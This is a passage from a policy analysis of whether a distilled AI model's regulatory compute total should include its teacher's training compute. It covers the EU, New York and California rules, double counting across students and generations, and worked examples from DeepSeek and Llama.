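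The Commission is stricter than these experts on synthetic text. They wanted to exclude the compute used to generate reusable text, partly because auditors would struggle to identify such text in a data set, though they acknowledged that Recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. The Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic text unless that text is public.

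Industry guidance does not address distillation directly. The Frontier Model Forum's brief mentions neither distillation nor synthetic data, and its closest principle concerns systems built from several models. If a developer combines separately trained models and then trains them further as a unit, all of their compute counts, but compute is counted separately for models that only work side by side. In ordinary distillation the teacher and student remain separate models, so this principle suggests that the teacher's training would not count toward the student.

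Another of the Forum's principles, however, favors counting the teacher's compute. The Forum excludes discarded versions of a model because the final model does not explicitly include information from them. That reason does not apply to teachers, because a student does contain information from its teacher, which is the purpose of distillation. It would apply to rejected synthetic text, which the Commission counts.

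### New York's distillation clause

Of these lawmakers, New York's came closest to the idea. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, with a compute cost of more than $100 million. The definition also included any model that a developer produced by distilling such a model, provided that the student's own compute cost more than $5 million.

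Under that provision, a student model inherited its teacher's status only if it met a minimum cost. This protected developers of very cheap students, including someone who trained a tiny model on a single page of a frontier model's output.

New York's $5 million minimum was high enough to exclude most of the small models that cause concern about distillation. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million. At that price, $5 million buys about 7×10^24 FLOP, enough to train a 70-billion-parameter model on 17 trillion tokens. The 3-billion-parameter student's own training would cost about $13,000, or less than $600,000 including the cost of generating its training text. New York would therefore not have regulated this student even if its teacher had been a frontier model.

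These prices are approximate, and according to the same study, compute gets cheaper each year. Developers could therefore have trained larger and larger students for less than $5 million unless the legislature lowered the figure.

It is also unclear whether the student's cost included generation compute. The act counted only compute in the "final training run". A teacher's compute might have counted if the teacher supplied logits during that run, but probably not if it wrote the training text months earlier. As in the EU, the developer's choice of method could have affected the result.

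The act's duties applied only to large developers, which limited the clause much further. A large developer was a company that had trained a frontier model and had spent more than $100 million on compute for training frontier models. Any company that trained an ordinary frontier model met both conditions, because that model alone had to cost more than $100 million. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling another company's frontier model would have met only the first condition, so it would have had no duties as a large developer even though its student was legally a frontier model.

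In practice, the clause mostly extended the duties of companies that already had a frontier model to cover its students. This was useful against the incognito teacher that Pistillo and Villalobos describe. The act required a safety protocol before a company deployed a frontier model, but it didn't count using a model for the company's own training or development as deployment. A company might have tried to argue that a teacher it used only to train other models had never been deployed. Under the clause, it would still have needed a safety protocol before selling a sufficiently expensive student.

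The definition of distillation left more gaps. It covered "supervised" training in which a larger model, or its output, helps to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities", so it included training on either the teacher's logits or its text. It excluded students as large as their teachers, and lawyers could have disputed whether "supervised" included methods in which a student is trained on its own answers.

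The capability condition made sense because some students, such as R1's smallest, are much weaker than their teachers. But a developer can't compare a student with its teacher until the student exists, so the condition removed the advance notice that a compute threshold provides.

The clause also covered only direct students of models that were themselves trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer could have avoided it by distilling a frontier model into a medium-sized model and then distilling that into the model it sold. Full inheritance would have counted the original teacher's compute at both steps.

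### Why New York removed it

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The original act was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, ninety days after it became law, so the distillation clause may formally have been in force for about a week.

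The public explanations for the change concern the act as a whole rather than distillation specifically. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that when Hochul signed the original, she objected that it would place broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity". Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the amendment brought New York's law closer to California's, which could make it easier for companies to comply in both states. The clause may have disappeared simply because New York copied California's definition, which has no similar clause.

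*S. 8828*, the New York State Senate's amending bill, defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. The definition does not mention teachers or synthetic data.

Much as in the EU, New York's definition treats building on a model's weights differently from training on its outputs. If a developer continues training an existing model, the original training counts, but if it trains a new student on that model's outputs, only the student's training counts on the natural reading, because the developer has not modified the teacher. The definition is less precise than the Commission's guidelines, though, because it does not settle whether the compute used to generate text for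 fine-tuning counts as part of the fine-tuning.

Under the amended law, a company that kept a frontier teacher to itself would still have duties concerning the teacher, though not the student it sold. A model trained with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier model whether or not its developer releases it. Large developers, which the law defines by revenue, must explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using such models internally. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of those risks, normally every three months.

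That addresses part of the problem that led people to propose inheritance. Regulators get information about the teacher, but the public learns little about the student. Before releasing a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of one, a developer must publish a report on its intended uses and restrictions. A company could argue that a separately trained student is neither. Under the amended law, large developers are to set out how they decide when a modification is substantial enough, which leaves much of that judgement to them.

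According to Cooley, the amended law lets New York's financial regulator consider additional reporting requirements, which California's regulator cannot do. Requiring disclosure of a student's teacher model would be a much smaller step than restoring the old clause.

### California and the federal government

California's SB 53 uses nearly the same definition as New York's amended law, so it also counts training that builds on existing weights but doesn't mention distillation. California looks for rules that give developers advance notice. A rule based on a teacher's compute would do this easily when a company distils its own model, but much less easily when it distils someone else's.

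California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, went into more detail about models made from other models. It covered derivatives of a regulated model, but these were all copies: unmodified, changed after training, given limited fine-tuning, or combined with other software. A model fine-tuned with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become a regulated model in its own right. A student trained from scratch is not a copy of its teacher, so even this longer definition would have left it out.

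The federal government has not adopted the rule. President Biden's executive order on AI, which is no longer in force, added up compute across the stages of a model's own training, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. The White House has since urged Congress to override state AI laws, which could affect the definitions in California and New York.

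## Does charging one teacher to many students count the same compute twice?

It does if someone adds up the students' totals. Under full inheritance, if one teacher has twenty students, each student's total includes all of the teacher's training compute, although the developer trained the teacher only once. Whether that matters depends on what the figures are for.

A threshold classifies models by comparing each one's total compute with a fixed number to decide whether that model deserves scrutiny. Charging the teacher's compute to every student does no harm here, because nobody adds the students' totals together. But researchers and governments also add up compute figures across models, companies or countries to learn how much compute went into AI. Counting the teacher's compute once for each student makes that sum larger than the amount actually used.

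### Twenty students of one teacher

Suppose the developer of the 400-billion-parameter teacher from the first section makes twenty 3-billion-parameter students. Each student specialises in a different subject, so the developer runs the teacher separately to generate text for each one. As before, training the teacher took 4.8×10^25 FLOP, and training each student and generating its text take a combined 8.2×10^23 FLOP.

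- Sum of the students' reported totals: 20 × (4.8×10^25 + 8.2×10^23) ≈ 9.8×10^26 FLOP
- Compute the developer spent: 4.8×10^25 + 20 × (8.2×10^23) ≈ 6.4×10^25 FLOP

Adding up the twenty students' totals overstates the compute the developer used by a factor of about 15. The sum is what the developer would have used if it had trained a separate teacher for each student. This doesn't change any student's classification, because each student's total of 4.9×10^25 FLOP is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP regardless of how many other students share its teacher.

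For any number of students, let T be the teacher's training compute, s the own and generation compute of each student, and N the number of students. Then

overstatement = N × (T + s) / (T + N × s)

With few students, T makes up most of the compute actually used, so the overstatement is close to a factor of N. With very many students, the compute for training them and generating their data outweighs T, and the overstatement approaches (T + s) / s. That limit is about 60 here, because training the teacher took about 59 times as much compute as each student adds.

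| Students | Sum of reported totals (FLOP) | Compute spent (FLOP) | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9×10^25 | 4.9×10^25 | none |
| 5 | 2.4×10^26 | 5.2×10^25 | 4.7 times |
| 20 | 9.8×10^26 | 6.4×10^25 | 15 times |
| 100 | 4.9×10^27 | 1.3×10^26 | 38 times |
| 1,000 | 4.9×10^28 | 8.7×10^26 | 56 times |

The limit is much higher if the students share their training text, as DeepSeek's did. The developer then generates the text once, but the compute used to generate it counts toward every student's total. With twenty students, the overstatement rises to about 20 times, and the limit rises to about 2,700 times because each further student adds only its own 1.8×10^22 FLOP to the compute actually used. Generation compute can already be counted repeatedly in the EU, where it counts toward each student's total even though the teacher's training compute does not.

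### Where people add compute up

Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* covers all of a company's compute spending on model development, including experiments, synthetic data and models it never releases. An unreleased teacher should be counted once in that total. Adding up student figures that each include the teacher's training compute would count it again with every student.

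Inherited totals would also distort comparisons between countries. Epoch AI tracks Chinese and non-Chinese language models by fitting a trend to the ten models with the most training compute in each group at any given time. The students of one very large teacher could take all ten places, and the trend would then include the same training run ten times. A Chinese student of an American teacher would also add American compute to the Chinese figures.

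Counting the teacher's compute toward every student can distort classification if regulators rank models. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. If a regulator did this by ranking inherited totals, the twenty students in the example could fill the whole list, with their teacher twenty-first because each student's total is slightly higher. A fixed threshold avoids this because a model's classification doesn't depend on how many others rank above it.

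Carbon accounting has a similar problem. Companies report emissions from their own operations as Scope 1, those from the energy they buy as Scope 2, and those from the rest of their supply chains or the use of their products as Scope 3. One company's Scope 1 emissions can therefore appear in its customers' Scope 3 figures. According to a glossary by the company Keslio, the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a widely used reporting standard, accepts this overlap when companies report their emissions and track their targets. But adding up Scope 3 totals across companies is not a valid way to estimate a region's emissions, because it can count the same emissions more than once.

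Counting the same compute more than once distorts comparisons as well as sums. The Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *Are corporate Scope 3 emissions far greater than Scopes 1 or 2?* points out that Scope 3 tends to look larger partly because many companies count the same emissions. Charging a teacher's full training compute to each of its students would likewise exaggerate how much of the world's training compute goes into distilled models.

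The parallel isn't exact, because a carmaker would normally count only the emissions from the steel it bought, while full inheritance counts all of the teacher's training compute toward every student.

### Dividing the teacher among its students

One objection is that counting a teacher's full compute toward every student ignores the compute saved by reusing the teacher. A developer who trains one teacher for twenty students uses 6.4×10^25 FLOP in total, while one who trains a separate teacher for each of the twenty uses 9.8×10^26. Under full inheritance, every student has the same total in both cases. Reuse is a large part of what makes distillation worthwhile, so it may seem fairer to assign each student only a share of the teacher's compute.

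In *Is Knowledge Distillation Actually Greener?*, Attieh, Mickus and colleagues (2026) estimate the carbon footprint of distilled translation models and explicitly choose how much of the teacher's footprint to assign to each student. A student's footprint includes all of the teacher's if the developer trained the teacher only to make that student, and none of it if the teacher's training is a sunk cost. If the developer reuses the teacher for K students, each student's footprint can include 1/K of the teacher's. Attieh and colleagues included the teacher's whole footprint in their main experiments, but none of it for students of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, because they could not reliably reconstruct the footprint of the teachers' pre-training.

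For a legal threshold, dividing the teacher's compute by the number of students would create a new loophole. If five students shared the example teacher, each would have a total of 1.04×10^25 FLOP, just above the EU's threshold. If the developer added a sixth, each total would fall to 8.8×10^24 FLOP, and all six students would be below the threshold. The sixth student could be a decoy that nobody uses, trained on text already generated for the others. At the prices in the previous section, even a 3-billion-parameter decoy would cost only about $13,000 to train.

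Distilling more students from the same teacher would leave the first five as capable as before. Reusing the teacher lowers the developer's cost per student, but a regulator is trying to judge what each student can do.

Dividing the teacher's compute among its students would also make a model's legal status unstable. A developer releasing its first student may not know how many will follow, so that student could be subject to the systemic-risk rules for a year and then stop being subject to them when a sixth student is released. If the teacher is an open-weight model, other people could lower each student's total by distilling more students from it.

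Other ways of dividing the teacher's compute among its students also have problems. If all of it counted toward only the first student, a developer could make a decoy student first. Counting a fixed share, such as one tenth, toward each student would remove that incentive. But the example student's total would then be only 5.6×10^24 FLOP, which would reopen the unreleased-teacher loophole that Pistillo and Villalobos describe.

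### What division is good for

Dividing the teacher's compute among its N students is useful for deciding whether distillation is worth the resources. In *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs*, Lambert and Luccioni (2026) measured the energy used at each stage of distillation. They used a teacher with 32 billion parameters and students with 1, 7 and 13 billion, all from the open OLMo-2 family. They fine-tuned each student in three ways: on existing answers without a teacher, on the teacher's stored logits, and on text the teacher wrote. The training data covered instruction following, mathematics and programming, and every run used the same type of chip.

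Producing the logits took 11.0 kilowatt-hours, and writing the text took 10.6. Both amounts were the same for every student size. If a developer uses the stored logits or text for N training runs, the teacher's energy use per run is the corresponding amount divided by N.

The students also needed less energy for their own training when they had a teacher, because they stopped improving sooner. Distillation therefore breaks even on energy after this number of runs:

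runs to break even = teacher's energy / energy saved in each student's training

| Student's parameters | What it learned from | Student training without a teacher (kWh) | Student training with a teacher (kWh) | Runs to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Logits | 6.30 | 5.20 | about 10 |
| 1 billion | Text | 6.30 | 5.35 | about 11 |
| 7 billion | Logits | 18.45 | 16.35 | 5–6 |
| 7 billion | Text | 18.45 | 16.60 | about 6 |
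| 13 billion | Logits | 33.15 | 30.05 | about 4 |
| 13 billion | Text | 33.15 | 28.65 | 2–3 |

Small students need more reuse because they save less energy per run. Without any reuse, distilling the 1-billion-parameter student took about 2.4 times as much energy as training it without a teacher, including data preparation and testing.

Even when a teacher was reused enough to break even on energy, the larger students were worse than models of the same size trained without one. Lambert and Luccioni scored each student by the fraction of the teacher's results it achieved, averaged over five tests. The 1-billion-parameter students scored about the same with or without a teacher. But the 7-billion-parameter student scored 0.90 without a teacher and no more than 0.79 with one, and the 13-billion-parameter student scored 0.99 without and at most 0.85 with.

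The study divides the energy equivalent of generation compute by N, leaving out the energy used to train the teacher. Including that energy would raise the number of runs needed to break even.

N also counts all training runs, including repeats with different settings, not just those that produce finished models. Reusing the stored logits for ten runs of the 7-billion-parameter student would cut the energy per run from 28.4 to 18.5 kWh, slightly less than the 19.5 kWh for training without a teacher. This saving is a good reason to store logits, but it would be a poor reason to regulate the student less, since nine of the ten runs might be experiments the developer discarded.

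Shares have the advantage of adding up correctly. The Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *What is Greenhouse Gas Accounting?* describes inventories that allocate physical emissions to companies and also give totals across them. Similarly, twenty shares of 2.4×10^24 FLOP add up to the teacher's 4.8×10^25. But each share understates the compute behind its student.

### Reporting the three amounts separately

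A regulator could get figures for both classification and aggregation if each student's developer reported the student's own compute, generation compute and inherited compute on separate lines. To classify a student, the regulator would add all three. To find the compute spent on a group of models, it would add only the first two lines for each student, then add each teacher's training compute once.

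| Line in the report | One student (FLOP) | Twenty students (FLOP) | What goes into the group's total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own compute | 1.8×10^22 | 3.6×10^23 | 3.6×10^23 |
| Generation compute | 8×10^23 | 1.6×10^25 | 1.6×10^25 |
| Inherited compute | 4.8×10^25 | 9.6×10^26 | 4.8×10^25, once |
| Total | 4.9×10^25 | 9.8×10^26 | 6.4×10^25 |

The inherited line would have to identify the teacher. Otherwise the regulator couldn't tell twenty students of one teacher from twenty students of different teachers that took the same compute to train. Identifying the teacher would also let the regulator count an unreleased teacher that has no report of its own, and avoid counting a teacher twice if it does have one.

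Shared training text needs the same treatment, because the compute used to generate it would otherwise appear on every student's second line. Lambert and Luccioni recommend that developers publish stored logits and synthetic data with a record of the energy used to produce them. A similar record in FLOP, with an identifier for each data set, would let a regulator count the compute for shared text only once.

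Casper and colleagues already ask for reports with a separate figure for each activity, so that auditors can check them, but leave open how to treat families of closely related models. The Frontier Model Forum makes the simpler suggestion that, for models built from the same foundation model, developers should report only the best version in a fixed period, such as six months. For the twenty students, this would avoid counting the teacher's compute repeatedly but miss about a quarter of the compute spent, because developers would not report the other nineteen students' own compute or generation compute.

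Researchers sometimes separate these stages already, but without giving a figure for each. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) compares distillation methods whose student training took 16 to 37 hours of chip time. It leaves out the reinforcement learning used to prepare teachers, which it treats as a separate stage. Readers can therefore compare the chip time used to train the students, but not the total for each method.

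Developers who estimate compute from chip-hours would need to change their method because, as Erben and colleagues note, such estimates can't be used to tell which technique used which operations. If a teacher supplies logits while its student trains on the same chips, the chip-hours combine the student's own compute with the generation compute. The developer could separate the two with the formulas from the first section.

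## How does the total grow over several generations of models?

A student can go on to teach other models. Under full inheritance, the compute total it passes on includes everything it inherited itself, so the formula for one generation becomes recursive:

model's total = own compute + generation compute + the totals of all its teachers

If a model starts from another model's weights, that model's total goes in too.

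### A small model with a large inheritance

Suppose the 3-billion-parameter student from the first section teaches a 1-billion-parameter model, which then teaches one with 100 million parameters. Each teacher runs once over its student's training text.

| Generation | Parameters | Training tokens | Own and generation compute (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 billion | 20 trillion | 4.8×10^25 | 4.80×10^25 |
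| 2 | 3 billion | 1 trillion | 8.2×10^23 | 4.88×10^25 |
| 3 | 1 billion | 1 trillion | 1.2×10^22 | 4.88×10^25 |
| 4 | 100 million | 100 billion | 2.6×10^20 | 4.88×10^25 |

The fourth model was not trained on any of the first model's outputs, but its total is nearly 190,000 times the compute used to train it and generate its training text. That total would still be far above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A total can't fall from one generation to the next, because each step only adds to the teacher's total.

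Capability can fall between generations, however, and the inherited total doesn't measure by how much. Busbridge and colleagues found that a teacher's training affects a student only through the teacher's loss, so anything the fourth model learned from the first had to pass through two much smaller models.

How fast totals grow depends on whether each generation uses more compute than the last. If every generation uses g times as much as the one before, the ancestors in a single line add at most 1/(g − 1) of the newest model's own compute. Epoch AI estimates that pre-training compute grows by a factor of four to five each year. At that rate, with one generation a year, the ancestors would add at most a third of the newest model's own compute, so counting them recursively makes little difference.

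The accumulation matters more when models stay the same size from one generation to the next. If each generation uses 2×10^24 FLOP and learns from the previous one, the sixth has a total of 1.2×10^25, which exceeds the EU's threshold even though each generation's own training used only a fifth of it. The rule would catch a company that had split one large project into six steps, but also one that simply replaced its modest model once a year.

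### Counting one ancestor several times

Distillation can use several teachers, and those teachers may share an ancestor. Suppose three 3-billion-parameter students of the 400-billion-parameter teacher teach a new 3-billion-parameter model. The new model trains on 1 trillion tokens, and all three teachers process every token, so its own training compute plus the teachers' generation compute is 3.6×10^22 FLOP.

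- Total under simple recursion: 3 × (4.88×10^25) + 3.6×10^22 ≈ 1.5×10^26 FLOP
- Compute spent on the model and all its ancestors: 4.8×10^25 + 3 × (8.2×10^23) + 3.6×10^22 ≈ 5.0×10^25 FLOP

Simple recursion puts the new model above the 10^26 threshold in California and New York, although the compute behind it is only half the threshold. Unlike the repeated counting across sibling students in the previous section, which left each student's own total unchanged, this repeated counting occurs within a single model's total and can change its classification.

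The error also compounds. If each generation had three models, and each learned from all three in the generation before, the number of times a model's total counts the compute of any one first-generation model would triple with each generation from the third on. By the seventh generation, each total would count it 243 times.

The remedy is to list every distinct training run among the model's ancestors and count each one once:

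model's total = own compute + generation compute + (own compute + generation compute of each distinct ancestor)

To count each model only once, the developer lists the model's teachers and any model whose weights it started from, does the same for each of those, and removes repeats before adding up the compute. The developer also counts the compute used to generate a shared data set only once. The corrected total still can't fall from one generation to the next, because a student's list includes its teacher and everything on its teacher's list.

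The developer therefore needs the teachers' lists as well as their totals. Three teachers with reported totals of 4.88×10^25 FLOP each could share almost all of their ancestry or none of it. The corrected sum is at least the largest teacher's total and at most the simple recursive sum. If both bounds are on the same side of a threshold, the totals are enough to show which side the corrected sum is on.

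A similar risk of double counting already exists in the EU when developers merge model weights. The European Commission counts the compute behind all the merged weights, but its guidelines don't cover models that share a base. Suppose a developer averages the weights of six fine-tuned versions of one base model that took 2×10^24 FLOP to train. Adding up the six versions gives at least 1.2×10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold, but the developer used little more than 2×10^24. The AI Act refers to the cumulative amount of computation used for training, and the natural reading is that the base counts once.

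### Models that teach themselves or each other

In self-distillation, a model learns from its own outputs. For example, it writes many solutions to each problem, the developer keeps the best ones, and the same model trains on them. The old model is both the improved model's teacher and the source of its weights, so simple recursion counts its compute twice and doubles the total with every round. For a model that took 10^23 FLOP to train, the total would exceed 10^25 FLOP after seven rounds. If each round used 10^21 FLOP, the correct total would be 1.07×10^23 FLOP.

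If the developer instead trains a new model from scratch on the old model's answers, the compute from both training runs counts toward the total.

Simple recursion fails when two models train together and learn from each other, because each model's total would include the other's, so the calculation would never end. The once-per-ancestor rule lets the calculation finish, but it gives both models the same total. If one used 2×10^25 FLOP and the other 5×10^24, each has a total of 2.5×10^25, no matter how much their abilities differ.

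According to Epoch AI, Meta distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth, and "codistilled" one of them, Maverick. Codistillation can mean that one model learns from another that is still in training. In that case, the student's total should include the teacher's compute only up to the last point at which the teacher supplied outputs, since later training can't have affected the student.

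### DeepSeek's family tree

DeepSeek's models show that real ancestries can be tangled. Casper and colleagues describe DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, as a student of R1. But *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1 was fine-tuned from V3's base model, V3-Base, and learned partly from V3's outputs. By name, each model is an ancestor of the other, so a regulator who applied the recursive formula to the names would never reach a total.

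Listing training runs instead of model names removes the circularity. The released R1 was trained on V3's outputs, so V3's teacher must have been an earlier model in the R1 series. DeepSeek built the released R1 and its predecessor R1-Zero on V3-Base. V3's teacher probably had the same base, though the way those two models were trained doesn't prove it.

The released R1 has a longer history, which *DeepSeek-R1* sets out in stages:

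1. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from V3-Base with reinforcement learning alone.
2. R1-Zero wrote solutions to several thousand problems, V3 tidied them up, and DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on the results.
3. Reinforcement learning then improved this model, which this section calls the intermediate model.
4. The intermediate model wrote about 600,000 solutions. DeepSeek added about 200,000 other samples, some of them reused from V3's training or written with V3's help.
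5. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on all 800,000 and finished with another round of reinforcement learning.

The fine-tuning in step 5 starts again from V3-Base, as *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) also points out. R1 therefore has none of the weight changes from the training of R1-Zero or the intermediate model, and it learned from both only through text.

Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* discusses an estimate of 3×10^24 FLOP for V3's training, nearly all of which went into V3-Base. The next table uses that figure, leaves out later training, which used much less compute, and assumes that V3's teacher was built on V3-Base.

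| Model | Where V3-Base enters | Times counted | Total under simple recursion (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Starting weights | 1 | 3×10^24 |
| V3 | Starting weights, R1-series teacher | 2 | 6×10^24 |
| Intermediate model | Starting weights, R1-Zero, V3 (twice) | 4 | 1.2×10^25 |
| R1 | Starting weights, intermediate model (four times), V3 (twice) | 7 | 2.1×10^25 |

Simple recursion would put R1 at twice the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Counting each ancestor once gives a little over 3×10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the threshold. If V3's teacher had a different base, R1's total would still include V3-Base five times, or 1.5×10^25 FLOP, before adding that other base. This overcount would carry over to all of R1's students, so even the 1.5-billion-parameter one would exceed the threshold.

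### What R1 added to V3's bill

V3's reported cost of under $6 million left out its teacher's cost, which had not been published at the time. Casper and colleagues therefore concluded that the actual costs were "much greater".

DeepSeek later published a training cost of $294,000 for R1 in the journal *Nature*, the first estimate the company had released, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. The breakdown in *DeepSeek-R1* can be compared directly with V3's because both models used the same type of chip. The dollar figures assume a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

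| Training | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3, including V3-Base | 2,788,000 | $5.58 million |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Remaining R1 training | 41,000 | $82,000 |

Adding all of R1's costs to V3's gives $5.87 million, about 5% more than V3's alone. The total is much higher only if it includes V3-Base twice, once for V3 and once for the teacher, which brings it to about $11.5 million.

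The teacher's published training cost gives little support to Casper and colleagues' example, but they may still be right that the full cost was much higher. The $294,000 figure excludes DeepSeek's preliminary experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model, and it is for the released R1, not the earlier version that taught V3. Under their principle, discarded attempts also count, and these could have cost a great deal.

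Outsiders overestimated the teacher's training compute, but that also matters little here. Epoch AI estimated R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at a fifth of V3-Base's pre-training compute, while the published chip-hours come to less than 4% of V3's. An error of that size changes V3's corrected total by about 16%, well within the 30% margin the Commission accepts.

### One uncertain link in Llama 3.2

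Meta made the two small text models in its Llama 3.2 series, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, by cutting down the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. It then trained them partly on logits from the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models. The 8-billion-parameter model supplied both weights and logits, so simple recursion would count its training compute twice.

That repetition is small. According to Epoch AI, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 models took roughly 6×10^24 FLOP, about twice as much compute as V3. The 8-billion-parameter model, trained on a similar amount of text, took about 7×10^23. One of the Commission's unnamed examples matches the smallest Llama 3.2 model in size and chip-hours, and the Commission estimates its training at 6.5×10^23. The three figures add up to about 7.4×10^24 FLOP, before adding the compute for the logits, so the smallest model is probably still below the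 EU's threshold.

The largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, would change the result. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) gives its training time as 30.84 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. By the Commission's hardware method, its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP if the chips achieved more than about a tenth of their peak speed. At 40% of peak speed, the compute is 4.4×10^25 FLOP, which would raise the small model's total to more than 5×10^25 FLOP.

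The 405-billion-parameter model could be an ancestor of Llama 3.2 in two ways. First, Meta used it to improve the smaller Llama 3.1 models in the later stages of their training, so it would count if Llama 3.2 took weights or logits from the finished versions of those models. The earlier base versions are the likelier source, though, because the pruning and the training on logits were part of pre-training. Second, the 405-billion-parameter model could have generated some of the synthetic text used to fine-tune Llama 3.2. If it generated even a few thousand of the answers in that text, all of its training compute would count.

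The same question applies to R1's students. *DeepSeek-R1* lists the base version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 as the starting point for one student. But the 70-billion-parameter student started from Llama 3.3 Instruct, which Meta had already fine-tuned to follow instructions. Tracing its ancestry would require finding out which models generated text for that fine-tuning.

### Model-written text on the public web

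A model can have ancestors that its developer didn't choose. DeepSeek trained V3-Base on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic data. But *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that some of those pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly.

According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek's researchers say that R1's success did not depend on training on rivals' outputs. That would not matter under full inheritance, which counts any model whose outputs went into the training data, however little they helped. OpenAI's models would be ancestors of V3-Base, and therefore of V3, R1 and all of R1's students.

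The same would be true of almost any model trained on a recent copy of the web. Suppose the chatbots whose text is common online took 5×10^26 FLOP to train in total. Every new model trained on that text would have a total at least that high, even a tiny one trained over a weekend. All would be above every threshold in the EU, California and New York, so the total would no longer separate powerful models from weak ones.

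Excluding public synthetic text avoids this, and the EU does so when it counts the compute used to generate synthetic data. Under full inheritance, the exclusion would also have to cover the compute used to train the models that wrote the text. But a developer could then publish its teacher's text and train a student on it without inheriting any compute.

### Where tracing could stop

Even without public text, an ancestry can include dozens of models from several companies. A limit on generations is the simplest way to shorten it, but a developer could get around the limit by inserting an extra model between the large teacher and the model it sells. Suppose a rule counted only the direct teacher's own run and the compute used to generate that teacher's training text. In the running example, the 3-billion-parameter student could teach another model of the same size on 1 trillion tokens. That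 would take 2.4×10^22 FLOP, or about $17,000 at the prices used earlier, and the final model's total would be 8.4×10^23 instead of 4.9×10^25. The final model might be somewhat worse than its teacher. Getting around a limit of two generations would require one more extra model.

Counting only models that wrote a minimum share of the training data would exclude minor contributors, such as a model that wrote a handful of examples. However, a small share of the data can have a large effect. The 800,000 samples used to train R1 and its students come to about 4.3 billion tokens, according to the averages in *DeepSeek-R1*. That is about 0.03% of the 14.8 trillion tokens V3-Base trained on, so even a 1% minimum would exclude the models that wrote the samples.

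Measuring the share within each stage of training would work better, since the reasoning samples made up about 94% of the tokens in that fine-tuning stage. A developer could still split the text generation among many teachers. With a 10% minimum, eleven students of one large model could each generate 9% of the text, and the rule would count neither their training compute nor the large model's. To prevent this, the rule would have to add up the shares of teachers with a common ancestor.

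Discounting inherited compute at each generation would gradually reduce an ancestor's contribution. If each step halves what a model inherits, the models in the first table have totals of 4.8×10^25, 2.5×10^25, 1.2×10^25 and 6.2×10^24 FLOP, so the last one falls below the EU's threshold. Totals in a line of equally large models would level off at twice the compute of one generation. If a model descends from an ancestor by several routes, the rule should use the shortest, because otherwise a developer could lower the total by adding a longer route.

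But the right discount is unknown, and the experiments described earlier suggest that a teacher's quality matters more than the number of steps. A developer could also lower the total by paying for extra models. Two, at about $17,000 each, would bring the 3-billion-parameter student's total below the threshold.

Casper and colleagues propose exempting models and data that others give away, which would stop the count at a different point. They argue that the compute behind such resources is often impossible to trace, and that because anyone can use them, they provide "a zero-effort floor for widely available capabilities". To stop a company from releasing a half-finished model just to exempt its compute, regulators could still count anything the same developer released in, for example, the six months before the new project began.

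This keeps the tracing mostly within one company, which has the records and can't shorten a model's ancestry by inserting extra models of its own. It exempts students of other developers' powerful open-weight models, and of the company's own releases once the six months have passed.

For R1's 32-billion-parameter student, it also gives the opposite result to the Commission's guidelines, because it would count DeepSeek's training of R1 but not Alibaba's training of the open Qwen weights.

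## Can a developer or regulator find out how much compute the teacher used?

Developers know how much compute they used to train their own teachers, and outsiders can make a good estimate for an open-weight teacher if its developer has published enough about its training. The compute for a closed teacher, available only through a paid service, is much harder to estimate, and outsiders are often wrong by a factor of two, and sometimes five. If the student's developer denies using a teacher, a regulator must first establish that it did.

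### A developer's own teacher

A company that trains both the teacher and the student has records of its chips, their running time, the teacher's size and the amount of training text. If the EU counted the teacher's training, such a company could easily estimate the compute within the 30% margin. The European Commission expects providers to document their assumptions and uncertainties, and to report a systemic-risk model's compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3×10^25 FLOP.

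A regulator mostly depends on the company for this information. The Commission can request it, and can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But it needs to know what to ask for, which is difficult if the company never released the teacher. The owner of the data centre may have separate records. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI trained its models in Microsoft's data centres in 2024.

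### An open-weight teacher

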